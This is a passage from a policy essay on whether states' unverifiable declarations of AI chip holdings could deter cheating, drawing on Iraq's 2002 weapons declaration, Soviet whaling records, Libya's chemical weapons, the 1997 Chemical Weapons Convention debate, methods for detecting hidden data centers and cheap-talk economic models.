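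In private, the British position was closer to the American one than Straw's statement suggests. Prime Minister Tony Blair told Blix on 22 November that the Iraqis should know it would be a material breach if Blix found their declaration false, and Blix agreed. Four days later, in a call with Bush, Blair accepted that the first significant thing inspectors found that Iraq had not declared would be a breach. British officials still insisted that the declaration alone could not be grounds for war, and wanted inspectors to find a serious discrepancy first.

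### How serious a falsehood, and who would decide

Even if everyone had accepted Yoo's reading, governments would still have disagreed about Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry found that the negotiators had reached unanimity through "deliberate ambiguities". The resolution left open how much non-compliance would amount to a material breach, who would decide this, and whether the Council would have to pass a second resolution before anyone used force.

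American officials spoke of "zero tolerance" for Iraqi breaches of the resolution. A British diplomat reported that hawks in Washington would be looking for the smallest breach as a reason to resume the countdown to war. The British Foreign Office thought a breach had to be serious to count as material. It had studied seven occasions since 1991 on which the Security Council had found Iraq in material breach, and concluded that in each case the Council had believed Iraq's conduct would seriously impede the inspectors. On 6 December, the day before Iraq delivered its declaration, the Foreign Office advised that the Council had no agreed criteria for material breach. Many American officials could only say that they would know a breach when they saw one. The British Ministry of Defence complained that this was no basis for planning.

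Governments also disagreed about who should decide whether Iraq had committed a material breach. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* records that Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, initially told Straw that only the Security Council could decide this. The UN's chief lawyer had similarly advised in 1992 that individual states should not make the assessment that would allow them to use force again. Yoo's opinion stated that the US President could decide this himself.

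In practice, the governments preparing to fight decided for themselves whether Iraq was in further material breach. By 14 March 2003, Goldsmith was satisfied that force could be lawful without a second resolution, and that day his office asked Blair to confirm in writing that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view", citing false statements or omissions and failure to comply. The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what specific grounds he had relied on.

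Paragraph 4 may also have mattered less than the argument over its wording suggests. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, thought the resolution's real strength lay in its first two paragraphs, which declared Iraq already in breach and gave it one last chance. An unsigned British paper compared Iraq's position to that of a convict with a suspended sentence. Most states joining a compute agreement would not already have been found in breach, so the legal case against one of them would have to depend more on the false declaration itself.

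### What the inspectors and governments concluded

Blix and the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave the Council their first assessments on 19 December. The Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002) collects these assessments and the reactions of several governments.

Blix said that his inspectors could neither confirm Iraq's denial nor disprove it. "A declaration cannot, if it stands alone, create confidence," he told the Council, because its statements needed support from documents or other evidence. Most questions remained open because Iraq had not supplied that evidence. In a few cases, including anthrax, he had information that seemed to contradict Iraq's account. Iraq had declared that it made 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed all of it. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq's equipment could have produced about three times as much.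 This calculation showed what Iraq could have made, which is weaker than evidence of what it did make or still had.

ElBaradei reported that the nuclear part of the declaration matched what the IAEA had established about the period up to 1998. He could not yet say whether Iraq's account of the years since then was accurate and complete.

Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, drew a much stronger conclusion the same day. He said the declaration contained "material omissions that, in our view, constitute another material breach", and he considered its denial of any banned programs the most brazen part. Asked whether Iraq had banned weapons, he said, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise." Straw called the declaration a very serious failure to comply but said it did not by itself trigger military action. France saw unanswered questions and wanted the inspections to continue.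 Russia said it would wait for the inspectors' assessment.

Powell treated Iraq's unproven account as false. The case for unverifiable declarations depends on distinguishing unproven claims from false ones. A falsifiable commitment stands until somebody produces evidence against it, whereas Powell required Iraq to produce evidence for its denial. He had some grounds for this, since paragraph 3 of the resolution required a complete account and inspectors had been asking for these records for years. But failing to account fully for weapons made in the 1980s is different from lying about whether Iraq had weapons in 2002.

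### What proved false and what proved true

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UN inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Kanetake notes that they found no stockpiles of operative chemical or biological weapons. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching the occupied country. In 2004 it reported finding no stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to be able to resume some programs once sanctions ended, which could make Iraq dangerous in the long run but did not make its denial of existing weapons false.

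Several smaller parts of Iraq's account were wrong or incomplete, and some of the alleged omissions had nothing behind them.

| Iraq's account | Reaction in December 2002 | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|
| It had no banned weapons and had made none since 1998 | Powell: brazen. Blix: neither confirmed nor disproved | Largely true |
| It did not list some empty chemical warheads at a storage depot | None, because the inspectors had not yet found them | Incomplete: inspectors found about a dozen in January 2003 |
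| It left out a table of imported growth media, used to grow bacteria, that it had given the UN in 1999 | Blix asked for an explanation | Incomplete, though the UN already had the table |
| It reported 13 missile tests beyond the permitted range | Blix told the Council about them | Accurate, and evidence of a violation |
| It did not mention seeking uranium from Niger | The US State Department accused Iraq of hiding it | The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991 |

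The dozen warheads are the clearest example of later evidence contradicting a declaration. They held no chemical agent, and Iraq said it had overlooked them. Under Yoo's reading, they were enough for a further material breach, while under the Foreign Office's, they would have counted only as part of a more serious pattern. They were not a reasonable ground for war, but they were better proof that the declaration was false than any omission on the State Department's list.

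In its regular six-monthly declarations, Iraq reported 13 flights of its Al Samoud missile beyond the 150-kilometer limit, the longest of 183 kilometers. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy a version called the Al Samoud 2 in February 2003, and Iraq was doing so when the invasion began. These declarations were useful because they gave inspectors figures showing that Iraq had broken a limit, which is different from the argument about false declarations. A compute declaration could do the same if a state honestly listed more chips than a cap allowed, perhaps because it disputed the conversion rate.

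The Niger accusation shows a danger in punishing omissions, which is that bad intelligence can make a truthful declaration look false. The United States had to prove that Iraq had tried to buy uranium before it could prove that Iraq had wrongly omitted the attempt. The State Department presented the attempt as a known fact and its omission as evidence of deceit. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, later said that policy on Iraq had rested on "flawed intelligence and assessments" that nobody had challenged, the Solicitors Journal reported.

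### The declarations of 1991 to 1995

Iraq had earned much of this suspicion. Blix reminded the Council that between 1991 and 1998 Iraq had submitted many declarations that it called full, final and complete, and that much in them had proved inaccurate, incomplete or unsupported.

In 1991 Iraq left most of its uranium enrichment work out of its first declarations and denied having a biological weapons program. Inspectors found enrichment equipment within months. That August, in Resolution 707, the Security Council condemned Iraq's violations as a material breach. The biological program took longer to uncover. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had imported far more growth media than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995, after months of questioning, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan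 the following month. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons and handed over a large collection of documents. That year it also admitted planning to spray biological agents from a remotely piloted MiG-21, which it had tested in 1991.

The earlier exposures of Iraq's false declarations support the defenders' argument much better than the events of 2002 do. In the earlier cases, inspectors had equipment and import records that Iraq's declarations could not explain, and Iraq eventually conceded the main facts. Governments that disagreed about sanctions or the use of force could still agree that Iraq had lied. In 2002 the accusers relied mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on intelligence that other governments could not examine. But the earlier exposures also depended heavily on inspectors working inside Iraq with wide powers of access, and a state that made an unverifiable compute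 declaration would not have admitted such inspectors.

### Why a true denial failed to convince

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes the bind that Iraq's years of lying had put it in. When a state that has cheated wants to be believed, revealing more about its past violations confirms that it lied and may invite punishment or further searches, but holding back keeps it under suspicion. She also found that Iraq's leaders had trouble getting their own officials to cooperate fully with inspectors.

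In 2002 Iraq handed over an air force record of the chemical munitions it had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. An UNSCOM inspector had once held this record but had not been able to keep it. Blix thought it might help settle how many munitions were left. But the disclosure was also a reminder that Iraq had withheld evidence for years, which gave others a reason to wonder what else it had kept back.

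Iraq destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping, or handing over, full records, so in 2002 it could not easily prove what it had destroyed. "The production of mustard gas is not like marmalade," Blix said in Baghdad, according to MEED's *Iraq delivers weapons declaration*, and he expected Iraq to have kept some records.

Some probabilities, invented for illustration, show how little a denial can change an observer's estimate in these circumstances. Suppose she thinks it 80 percent likely that Iraq holds banned weapons. She expects Iraq to deny it 95 times out of 100 if it has them, and every time if it doesn't. After the denial, her estimate falls only to (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2), or about 79 percent, because she expected a denial in either case.

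Inspections can then change her mind, but only if she trusts them to find what is there. If she thinks inspectors would find hidden weapons four times out of five, and they find none, her estimate falls to about 43 percent. If she thinks they would succeed only one time in five, it falls to about 75 percent. The British government was close to the second position. The Iraq Inquiry found that the government remained convinced that Iraq had kept banned weapons and attributed the lack of evidence to successful concealment.

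Other evidence in Iraq's favor also had little effect. A UN review panel had reported in March 1999 that Iraq had lost most of its banned programs, although important questions remained. By early January 2003, Blair had concluded that Iraq had had "no change of heart". According to the Iraq Inquiry, British officials believed soon after the declaration that Bush had decided to take military action early in 2003 if Saddam was still in power and had not disarmed. An honest declaration could have saved Iraq only if its readers were willing to believe it, and the most powerful of them probably were not by then.

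For compute declarations, the lesson depends on a state's record. A government with no history of false declarations might gain some trust from a specific one, particularly if it includes details that outsiders can partly check. A government that rivals have already caught hiding chips may not be believed the next time, even if its declaration is true. A state that foresees this has a reason to tell the truth the first time, but once it has lied, the prospect of being disbelieved weakens its reason to become honest.

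### What a compute clause would have to settle

Resolution 1441 shows that governments with opposing interests can agree on a text that makes a false declaration a breach. China, Russia and the United States all voted for it, but the duty to declare truthfully fell only on Iraq. Under a compute agreement, the governments writing the clause would also be bound by it, which gives them a reason to draft it more carefully.

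They would first need to define how large an omission must be to count as a breach. Arvenia, the fictional state that declared 400,000 H100-equivalents, might overlook a crate of old chips in a university basement. If any omission counted, a hostile government could use the crate against Arvenia, as Bush's officials might have used the empty warheads against Iraq. If the rules allowed small omissions and gave states time to correct their declarations, a later accusation would be more likely to concern something important.

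The clause would also need a standard of proof. Suppose sales records suggest that Arvenia bought 460,000 H100-equivalents, 60,000 more than it declared. Powell's approach would treat the missing 60,000 as an omission until Arvenia accounted for them. They might be in a secret data center, but a dealer might also have resold them abroad, or the records might count the same shipment twice. The agreement could let other parties demand an explanation and an inspection because of the gap, but allow a finding of breach only for chips that someone has located or traced to Arvenia on the declared date. Some cheaters would escape under this rule, but it would prevent a rival from using its own poor estimate as proof that another state lied.

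The hardest question is who should judge a declaration. The Security Council could judge Iraq because Iraq had no veto, but the United States and China, which have the most reason to watch each other's compute, each have one. A separate technical body could at least publish findings of fact and leave the response to governments. Blix and ElBaradei did nearly this in December 2002, when they reported which parts of Iraq's account the evidence contradicted, supported, or left open. Their assessments proved much more accurate than Powell's.

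Precision on these points would make an agreement harder to reach. The first American and British draft of Resolution 1441 would have authorized force in response to a further material breach, and France and Russia refused to accept it. The Council voted unanimously only after the sponsors dropped that link and assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers". Negotiators of a compute agreement would also be tempted to leave the consequences vague to get signatures. Governments would then argue over the consequences after an accusation, when each would know which answer favored it.

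## Whether a false compute declaration would come to light

Without inspectors like those who exposed Iraq's false declarations in the 1990s, evidence that a compute declaration was false would have to come from the chip trade, satellites, foreign intelligence services, the declaring state's employees or, much later, its archives.

These sources differ in which parts of a specific declaration, such as the one by the fictional state of Arvenia, they can contradict.

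| Evidence | Could it refute a stated number? | A stated location? | A completeness statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Yes, for the national total | Seldom, because a sale need not show where the chips ended up | Yes, if they tie undeclared chips to an owner on the declared date |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Only if the number is far off | Yes | Partly: they can reveal a large unlisted building, but not what is inside |
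| Foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes, though other governments may not believe it |
| Employees | Yes, for the site where they work | Yes | Yes, if they work at an unlisted site |
| Archives opened by a later government | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Records of chip sales

*How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) for the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small an AI facility can be before outsiders can no longer find it. It reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through this narrow supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites.

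Researchers have already tied 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

In Plan A, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to supervise AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's more optimistic estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unaccounted for. The estimate assumes that both governments send auditors into chip companies and use the companies' customer records, which is much more access than an unverifiable declaration provides. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the same plan, estimate that about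 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare. But that figure describes where chips are now, and a treaty could give owners a reason to move them.

The figures become imprecise when buyers want to avoid notice, as they do with smuggled chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate could not disprove a Chinese declaration of 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or one of 1.2 million. A declaration of zero would be much harder to defend, because Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true amount is above 300,000.

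A single shipment documented by an invoice with a buyer's name and a date can be stronger and more direct evidence against a declaration than a statistical estimate, but it usually involves far fewer chips. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, cites reports of a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. It also describes the arrest of three people in Singapore on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. At the price of the first order, $390 million would buy about 7,800 H100s, a little over 1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate.

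### Satellites and electricity

A large AI data center stands out from above because it needs more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, the smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centers. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better unpublished methods.

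The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is trying to, outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Their conclusion is a better guide than Scher and colleagues' more optimistic view about detecting 10,000-chip sites, because a state that leaves a site out of its declaration presumably wants to hide it.

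Analysts who use satellite images also depend on other records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American sites from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and images of cooling equipment. The evidence for one of xAI's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, included turbines across the state border in Mississippi. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also uses images to follow the industry's expansion. Analysts would have less evidence in a country that does not publish its permits.

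Electricity data can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to study individually. The range is a 70 percent confidence interval, and the estimate probably misses some Chinese facilities. Some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mining, use power as steadily as data centers do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Outsiders would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a government could forbid.

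These methods are much better at testing a declared location than a declared number. If Arvenia says that Port Halden holds 240,000 H100-equivalents and a satellite image shows an empty field, the declaration is false. If the image shows a data center, the site's power supply gives only a rough idea of how many chips are inside. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, Port Halden would need about 240 megawatts. Equipment for 400 megawatts would look suspicious, but Arvenia could be planning to expand. The conversion is also uncertain, because newer chips deliver more computing power per megawatt.

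### Intelligence services and employees

An intelligence service might intercept messages about an undeclared cluster or recruit someone who works there. It could therefore refute any part of a declaration without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues give intelligence more weight than satellite images and open sources, which they treat only as supplements, but warn that third parties would find intelligence harder to verify.

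A false declaration has few consequences if only one government knows about it, and after the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, other governments have reason to doubt intelligence they cannot examine. An intelligence agency that does not want to reveal its sources can sometimes direct others to evidence they can check, for instance by giving a satellite company the coordinates of a building or telling customs investigators which dealer to look at.

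Employees can both report a false declaration and prove that it is false. One technician with photographs of chips and their serial numbers at an unlisted site could disprove a country's claim that its declaration is complete, even if she knew nothing about the rest of the country. A senior defector can reveal more, as Hussein Kamel did after leaving Iraq in 1995.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, a more optimistic view of employees than that of Baker and colleagues. But it assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperating. A state that refuses inspections is unlikely to let foreigners question its engineers, so exposing a false declaration would depend on people who come forward on their own, possibly at great risk.

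An employee also has to know that the declaration is false. A technician may know exactly what is in her building but not whether her government has declared it. If the declaration is sealed or only diplomats can read it, she may not realize she has anything to reveal.

### How long a lie might last

None of these studies estimates the yearly chance of exposure. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a detection method works for a facility of a given size, but do not say how long detection would take. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 verification mechanisms, including a group for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Anyone estimating how soon a false declaration would come to light therefore has to assume a rate.

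If a lie has the same chance *p* of being exposed each year, the chance that it is exposed within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which depends heavily on *p*.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 23% | 40% |
| 18% | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

If a false declaration has a 5 percent chance of being detected each year, it is more likely than not to go undetected for a decade. With a 30 percent chance each year, the odds of it going undetected for two years are about even.

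The middle row shows how small chances of disclosure add up across many people. Suppose 200 people know about a secret cluster, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of speaking out in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one speaks out is about 18 percent. With only 20 insiders, that chance would be about 2 percent. A large data center needs builders, electricians, purchasing staff and technicians, so 200 may be a low estimate, although some of them would not know what the building was for.

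The assumption that the insiders are independent is doubtful, because they work for the same employer and fear the same police. The state may have chosen them for their loyalty, and if it has frightened one of them into silence, it has probably frightened the rest.

Suppose instead that outsiders in this example cannot tell whether they are dealing with an open state, where each insider has a 0.2 percent yearly chance of speaking out, or a closed one, where nobody ever does. They think the two are equally likely, so the average chance per insider is still 0.1 percent. The chance of exposure in the first year falls only slightly, from 18 to 16.5 percent. The chance of exposure within ten years falls much more, from 86 to 49 percent, because insiders in a closed state never speak out, however many years pass.

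Dependence can also work against the state. Once one engineer has defected and described a site, colleagues who would never have gone first may confirm the story. This makes full exposure more likely after the first disclosure, but does not make the first one come sooner.

### Soviet whaling and Libya's chemical weapons

Soviet whaling is a historical example of false declarations that came to light. Starting in the late 1940s, the Soviet Union sent false catch reports to international regulators for decades. It reported killing about 2,700 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere, but its fleets had killed more than 48,000. Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the deception in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet biologists had kept copies of the real catch records, and scientists used them to correct the figures during the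 1990s.

By then, the earliest false returns had gone unexposed for about 45 years, even though thousands of people had worked on the whaling fleets. If 2,000 of them had each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of speaking out each year, the chance of exposure in a single year would have been about 86 percent. They clearly did not act independently. They lived in a state that controlled the press and foreign travel, and many sailors who saw the whales killed may never have known what Moscow reported.

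Outsiders had some reason for suspicion long before 1993. In the early 1960s, humpback whales became scarcer off Australia and New Zealand than the reported catches could easily explain. This suggested that some figure was wrong, but outsiders could not tell from it whose figure was wrong or by how much.

Libya's lie was smaller and did not last as long. When Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. International inspectors checked this stock, which was real, so their visits did not reveal that the government had left anything out. The omission lasted more than seven years, until rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011 and the new authorities reported further chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed in early 2012 that these included artillery shells designed for chemical use and more mustard agent.

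Neither case fits a high rate of exposure. If a lie had a 30 percent chance of being exposed each year, it would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting seven years and almost no chance of lasting 45. If the yearly chance were 5 percent, those figures would be about 70 percent and 10 percent. Two cases cannot establish a rate, and both come from closed states. They also leave out undiscovered lies, which would make the typical delay longer if they could be counted.

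In both cases the full truth came out only after a change of regime, and a treaty cannot determine when that will happen. Archives are the most complete evidence on the list, since they may contain the purchase orders, site plans and internal counts that officials used to prepare the false declaration. But they are the least useful for deterrence, because a leader who expects to stay in power for life has little reason to worry about what his successors will publish. Elected leaders have more reason to worry, since a rival party may gain access to their files within a few years.

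### Exposure after the advantage has been used

The Soviet correction helped scientists understand what had happened to the whales, but it came too late to save them. Critics of compute declarations can object that a false declaration would also be exposed too late, and the pace of AI development strengthens this objection. Chips become outdated within a few years, and better models replace older ones within months. The owner of a secret cluster could train a model and copy it elsewhere long before anyone found the building.

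Outsiders have little time to catch a cheater whose training run lasts six months. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year, the chance of exposure before the run ends is about 2.5 percent. Even at 30 percent a year, it is only about 16 percent.

Whether exposure would come in time depends on whether one secret run is enough to gain a lasting advantage. The AI Futures Project calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a state using the 1.5 percent of its compute it had hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. If they are right, a false declaration could be exposed before the state gained such an advantage, since even a 5 percent chance of exposure each year gives a 40 percent chance within ten years.

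But these calculations assume that the two governments monitor nearly all the other chips. If a state only had to make an unverifiable declaration, it might hide much more than 1.5 percent, and it could also misuse the chips it had declared. *Introducing Plan A* warns that an AI system that needs a city-sized data center today may later need only academic-grade hardware. As the necessary cluster shrinks, a cheating state needs less time and leaves less for outsiders to see.

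Defenders can reply that invoices, serial numbers and dated satellite images outlast the chips. 404 Media notes that users of Epoch AI's map can step through images of a data center's construction. If a defector identifies a building in 2031, analysts can check what stood there in 2028, when the state made its declaration. This evidence makes a late accusation easier to prove, but it doesn't make the accusation come sooner.

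The defenders also reply that a secret cluster has insiders from the first day, because people have to buy the chips, construct the building and install the machines before training begins. If that takes two years and the training another six months, the chance of exposure before the run ends rises to about 12 percent at the 5 percent rate and 59 percent at the 30 percent rate.

This helps only if the declaration is false during those two years. Arvenia's declaration covers chips in storage but not a half-finished data center or chips on order. If an engineer revealed the project before any chips arrived, the declaration would still be true. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring states to declare large orders and sites under construction. The requirement would do little about a state that already had enough undeclared chips and a place to run them when the agreement began, because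 that state could start training at once.

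## The objection that cheaters simply lie

Sceptics expect a state that is willing to break an agreement to lie in its declaration too. A government that already has secret chips when the agreement begins can sign a false declaration on the first day and lose nothing until somebody finds the chips. Honest and dishonest states would therefore submit declarations that look alike, and other governments would be no better at telling them apart. Some sceptics add that declarations would do harm, because governments that believed them would stop looking for secret chips.

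### What opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued

In April 1997 the US Senate had to decide whether the United States would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans its members from making or keeping chemical weapons. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains that members must declare any such weapons they have and the facilities that store and produce them, and must let international inspectors examine what their chemical industries declare. Opponents of joining were therefore attacking declarations that inspectors would check. If cheaters could lie safely despite inspections, lying about compute that nobody inspects would be even safer.

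Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "worse than nothing" on 23 April because it would give Americans "a false sense of security" (Congressional Record, 1997). He said that Russia, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, was already lying about its chemical stockpiles.

Dick Cheney, a former defense secretary, raised this objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in a letter read out at a hearing on 8 April and printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He wrote that the countries likely to comply were unlikely ever to threaten the United States, and that the governments that worried him "are likely to cheat on the CWC even if they do participate". He argued that Americans would then grow complacent, because they would hear that Washington had dealt with chemical weapons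 when it had not. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* likewise warned that the treaty "will only deceive law-abiding countries".

Cheney claimed that cheaters would carry on as before and that everyone else would relax. Either claim could be true without the other. If a treaty didn't change cheaters' behavior but their rivals stayed as watchful as before, it would be useless but not dangerous.

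Senator Jon Kyl made the first claim in a statement printed in the Congressional Record of 1 May 1997, a week after the vote. He argued that nations with no interest in chemical weapons would obey the treaty and that the rest would ignore it, whether or not they had joined. Violators faced no fixed penalty, only the possible loss of treaty privileges and a report to the United Nations. Kyl also quoted a 1993 American intelligence estimate that a determined state could thwart inspections of undeclared sites and keep a small secret program.

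Part of Kyl's case depended on how easy chemical weapons are to hide. He noted that a Japanese cult had made the nerve agent sarin in an 8-by-12-foot room, and that a former CIA director had testified that a factory could remove every trace of weapons production in under nine hours. This part of the argument applies only to small AI clusters. Sixteen H100s, the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, would fit easily in a room that small, but nobody could clear out 100,000 chips overnight.

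### How the treaty's supporters answered

Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who supported the treaty, acknowledged that a dedicated state might run a secret program undetected. Ken Adelman, a former arms control official who also endorsed it, called it "virtually unverifiable". Supporters still argued that the treaty would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, quoted Ronald Lehman, who had run the US arms control agency under the first President Bush. Lehman was not highly confident that the United States would detect violations, but thought that "the cheater must still worry that we might". The Congressional Record (1996) quotes much the same argument from Warren Christopher, made while he was Secretary of State.

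Madeleine Albright, Christopher's successor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that rejecting the treaty because some states would violate it was like having no law against drug smuggling because some people smuggle drugs. Her comparison shows that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. It is a weaker answer to Kyl, who thought the treaty would deter none of the countries that mattered. The comparison also fits unverifiable declarations poorly, because police and customs officers can search for smuggled drugs.

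The supporters also argued that the treaty would change what other governments could do about a stockpile they had found. Albright pointed out that keeping chemical weapons was still legal, and that Iraq had legally produced the gas it used against Kurdish villagers. Biden predicted that other governments would tolerate an American strike on a Libyan stockpile only if the United States had joined the treaty.

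States that stayed out would also face trade restrictions. Biden explained that members would stop trading the chemicals on one list with them after three years, and possibly those on another list after five. Some of these answers to the objection depend more on inspectors than others.

| The supporters' answer in 1997 | Would it hold for a compute declaration that nobody can check? |
|---|---|
| Inspections would supply intelligence that the United States lacked | No |
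| Cheaters could never be sure of escaping detection | Partly: they would still have to fear defectors, satellites and sales records |
| Possession would become illegal, so proof of possession would be enough | Yes, if the agreement makes accuracy a duty |
| States that refused to join would lose trade | Yes, if members stop selling them chips, but a state that makes its own would lose less |

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). This settled the question of US membership, but people could still disagree about whether the treaty would deter cheaters.

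### Why free statements carry little information

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when people can make or falsify them without expense or penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982. In such models, a statement is credible only to the extent that the sender's and receiver's interests overlap, as Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) explain in *Truth and Deception*.

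An example shows how much overlap matters. Suppose rivals know only that Arvenia has between zero and 1 million H100-equivalents, with every number equally likely. Arvenia wants them to believe it has 100,000 fewer than it does, and an estimate below that target is as bad for it as one equally far above. Arvenia cannot make an exact figure credible, because if rivals took every figure at face value, it would declare 400,000 when it had 500,000.

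A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose Arvenia says only whether it has more or less than 700,000 chips. Rivals will guess the middle of the range it reports, which is 350,000 for "less" and 850,000 for "more". A state with exactly 700,000 chips wants them to guess 600,000, which is 250,000 away from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. A state with fewer chips does better by saying "less" and one with more does better by saying "more", so both tell the truth.

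In this example, the dividing line is 500,000 plus twice the amount by which the state wants to seem smaller. If that amount is 250,000, the line reaches 1 million, so every state says "less" and rivals learn nothing from the declaration.

A cheater's interests usually differ even more from those of its rivals, because it wants them to think it is obeying the rules however many chips it has hidden. The sceptics are therefore right under cheap talk, no matter how specific the declaration is.

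### What changes when lying has a cost

Navin Kartik's 2009 model includes a lying cost, which is whatever a party loses by making a false statement. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, note that the cost in his main example depends on how far the statement is from the truth and is zero when the statement is true. Such a cost changes what a party says even without an audit.

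In a simple version, each chip that rivals fail to count is worth the same to Arvenia, while the lying cost grows with the square of the lie. If the benefit is 1 per chip and a lie of size *d* costs (*c*/2) × *d*², omitting one more chip adds about *c* × *d* to the cost. Arvenia omits chips until this added cost equals the benefit, at *d* = 1/*c*. If 1/*c* is 50,000 and Arvenia has 400,000 H100-equivalents, it declares 350,000. Doubling *c* halves the lie to 25,000.

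Rivals who know that Arvenia understates its stock by 50,000 chips can add them back and get the right number, so the lie does not deceive them. If Arvenia had declared its true 400,000, they would have concluded that it had 450,000. The correction also fails for states with small stocks, because no state can declare fewer than zero chips. These states would all declare zero, and rivals could not tell them apart.

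Bertomeu and Cheynel distinguish lying from deceiving and ask which a penalty should target. In their model, a lie is a statement that breaks the rules of an agreed language, and a deception is a statement that leaves the receiver with a wrong belief. The agreed language is itself imperfect, as the rates for converting chips into H100-equivalents would be in a compute agreement. If the treaty rates a chip as two H100s but it performs like one on the work that matters, a state can follow the rules exactly and still mislead its rivals.

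Heavier penalties for literal falsehood reduce lying, but senders then pass on more of the language's errors, so receivers learn less about what they care about. Penalizing deception more heavily instead makes senders correct for those errors, so their reports become more informative, even though they contain larger lies that receivers can predict and allow for.

In the model, when errors in the conversion rates vary as much as states' true capacities do, penalizing only lies, meaning literally false statements, lets rivals resolve half of their uncertainty about a state's capacity, measured as variance. Adding an equal penalty for deception raises this share to about 72 percent, but also makes the average lie about a quarter larger. If the penalty for deception stays and the penalty for lying is cut almost to zero, the share approaches 100 percent, but the lies grow without limit and become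 ruinous for the sender. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the most efficient policy combines a heavy penalty for deception with some tolerance for lying.

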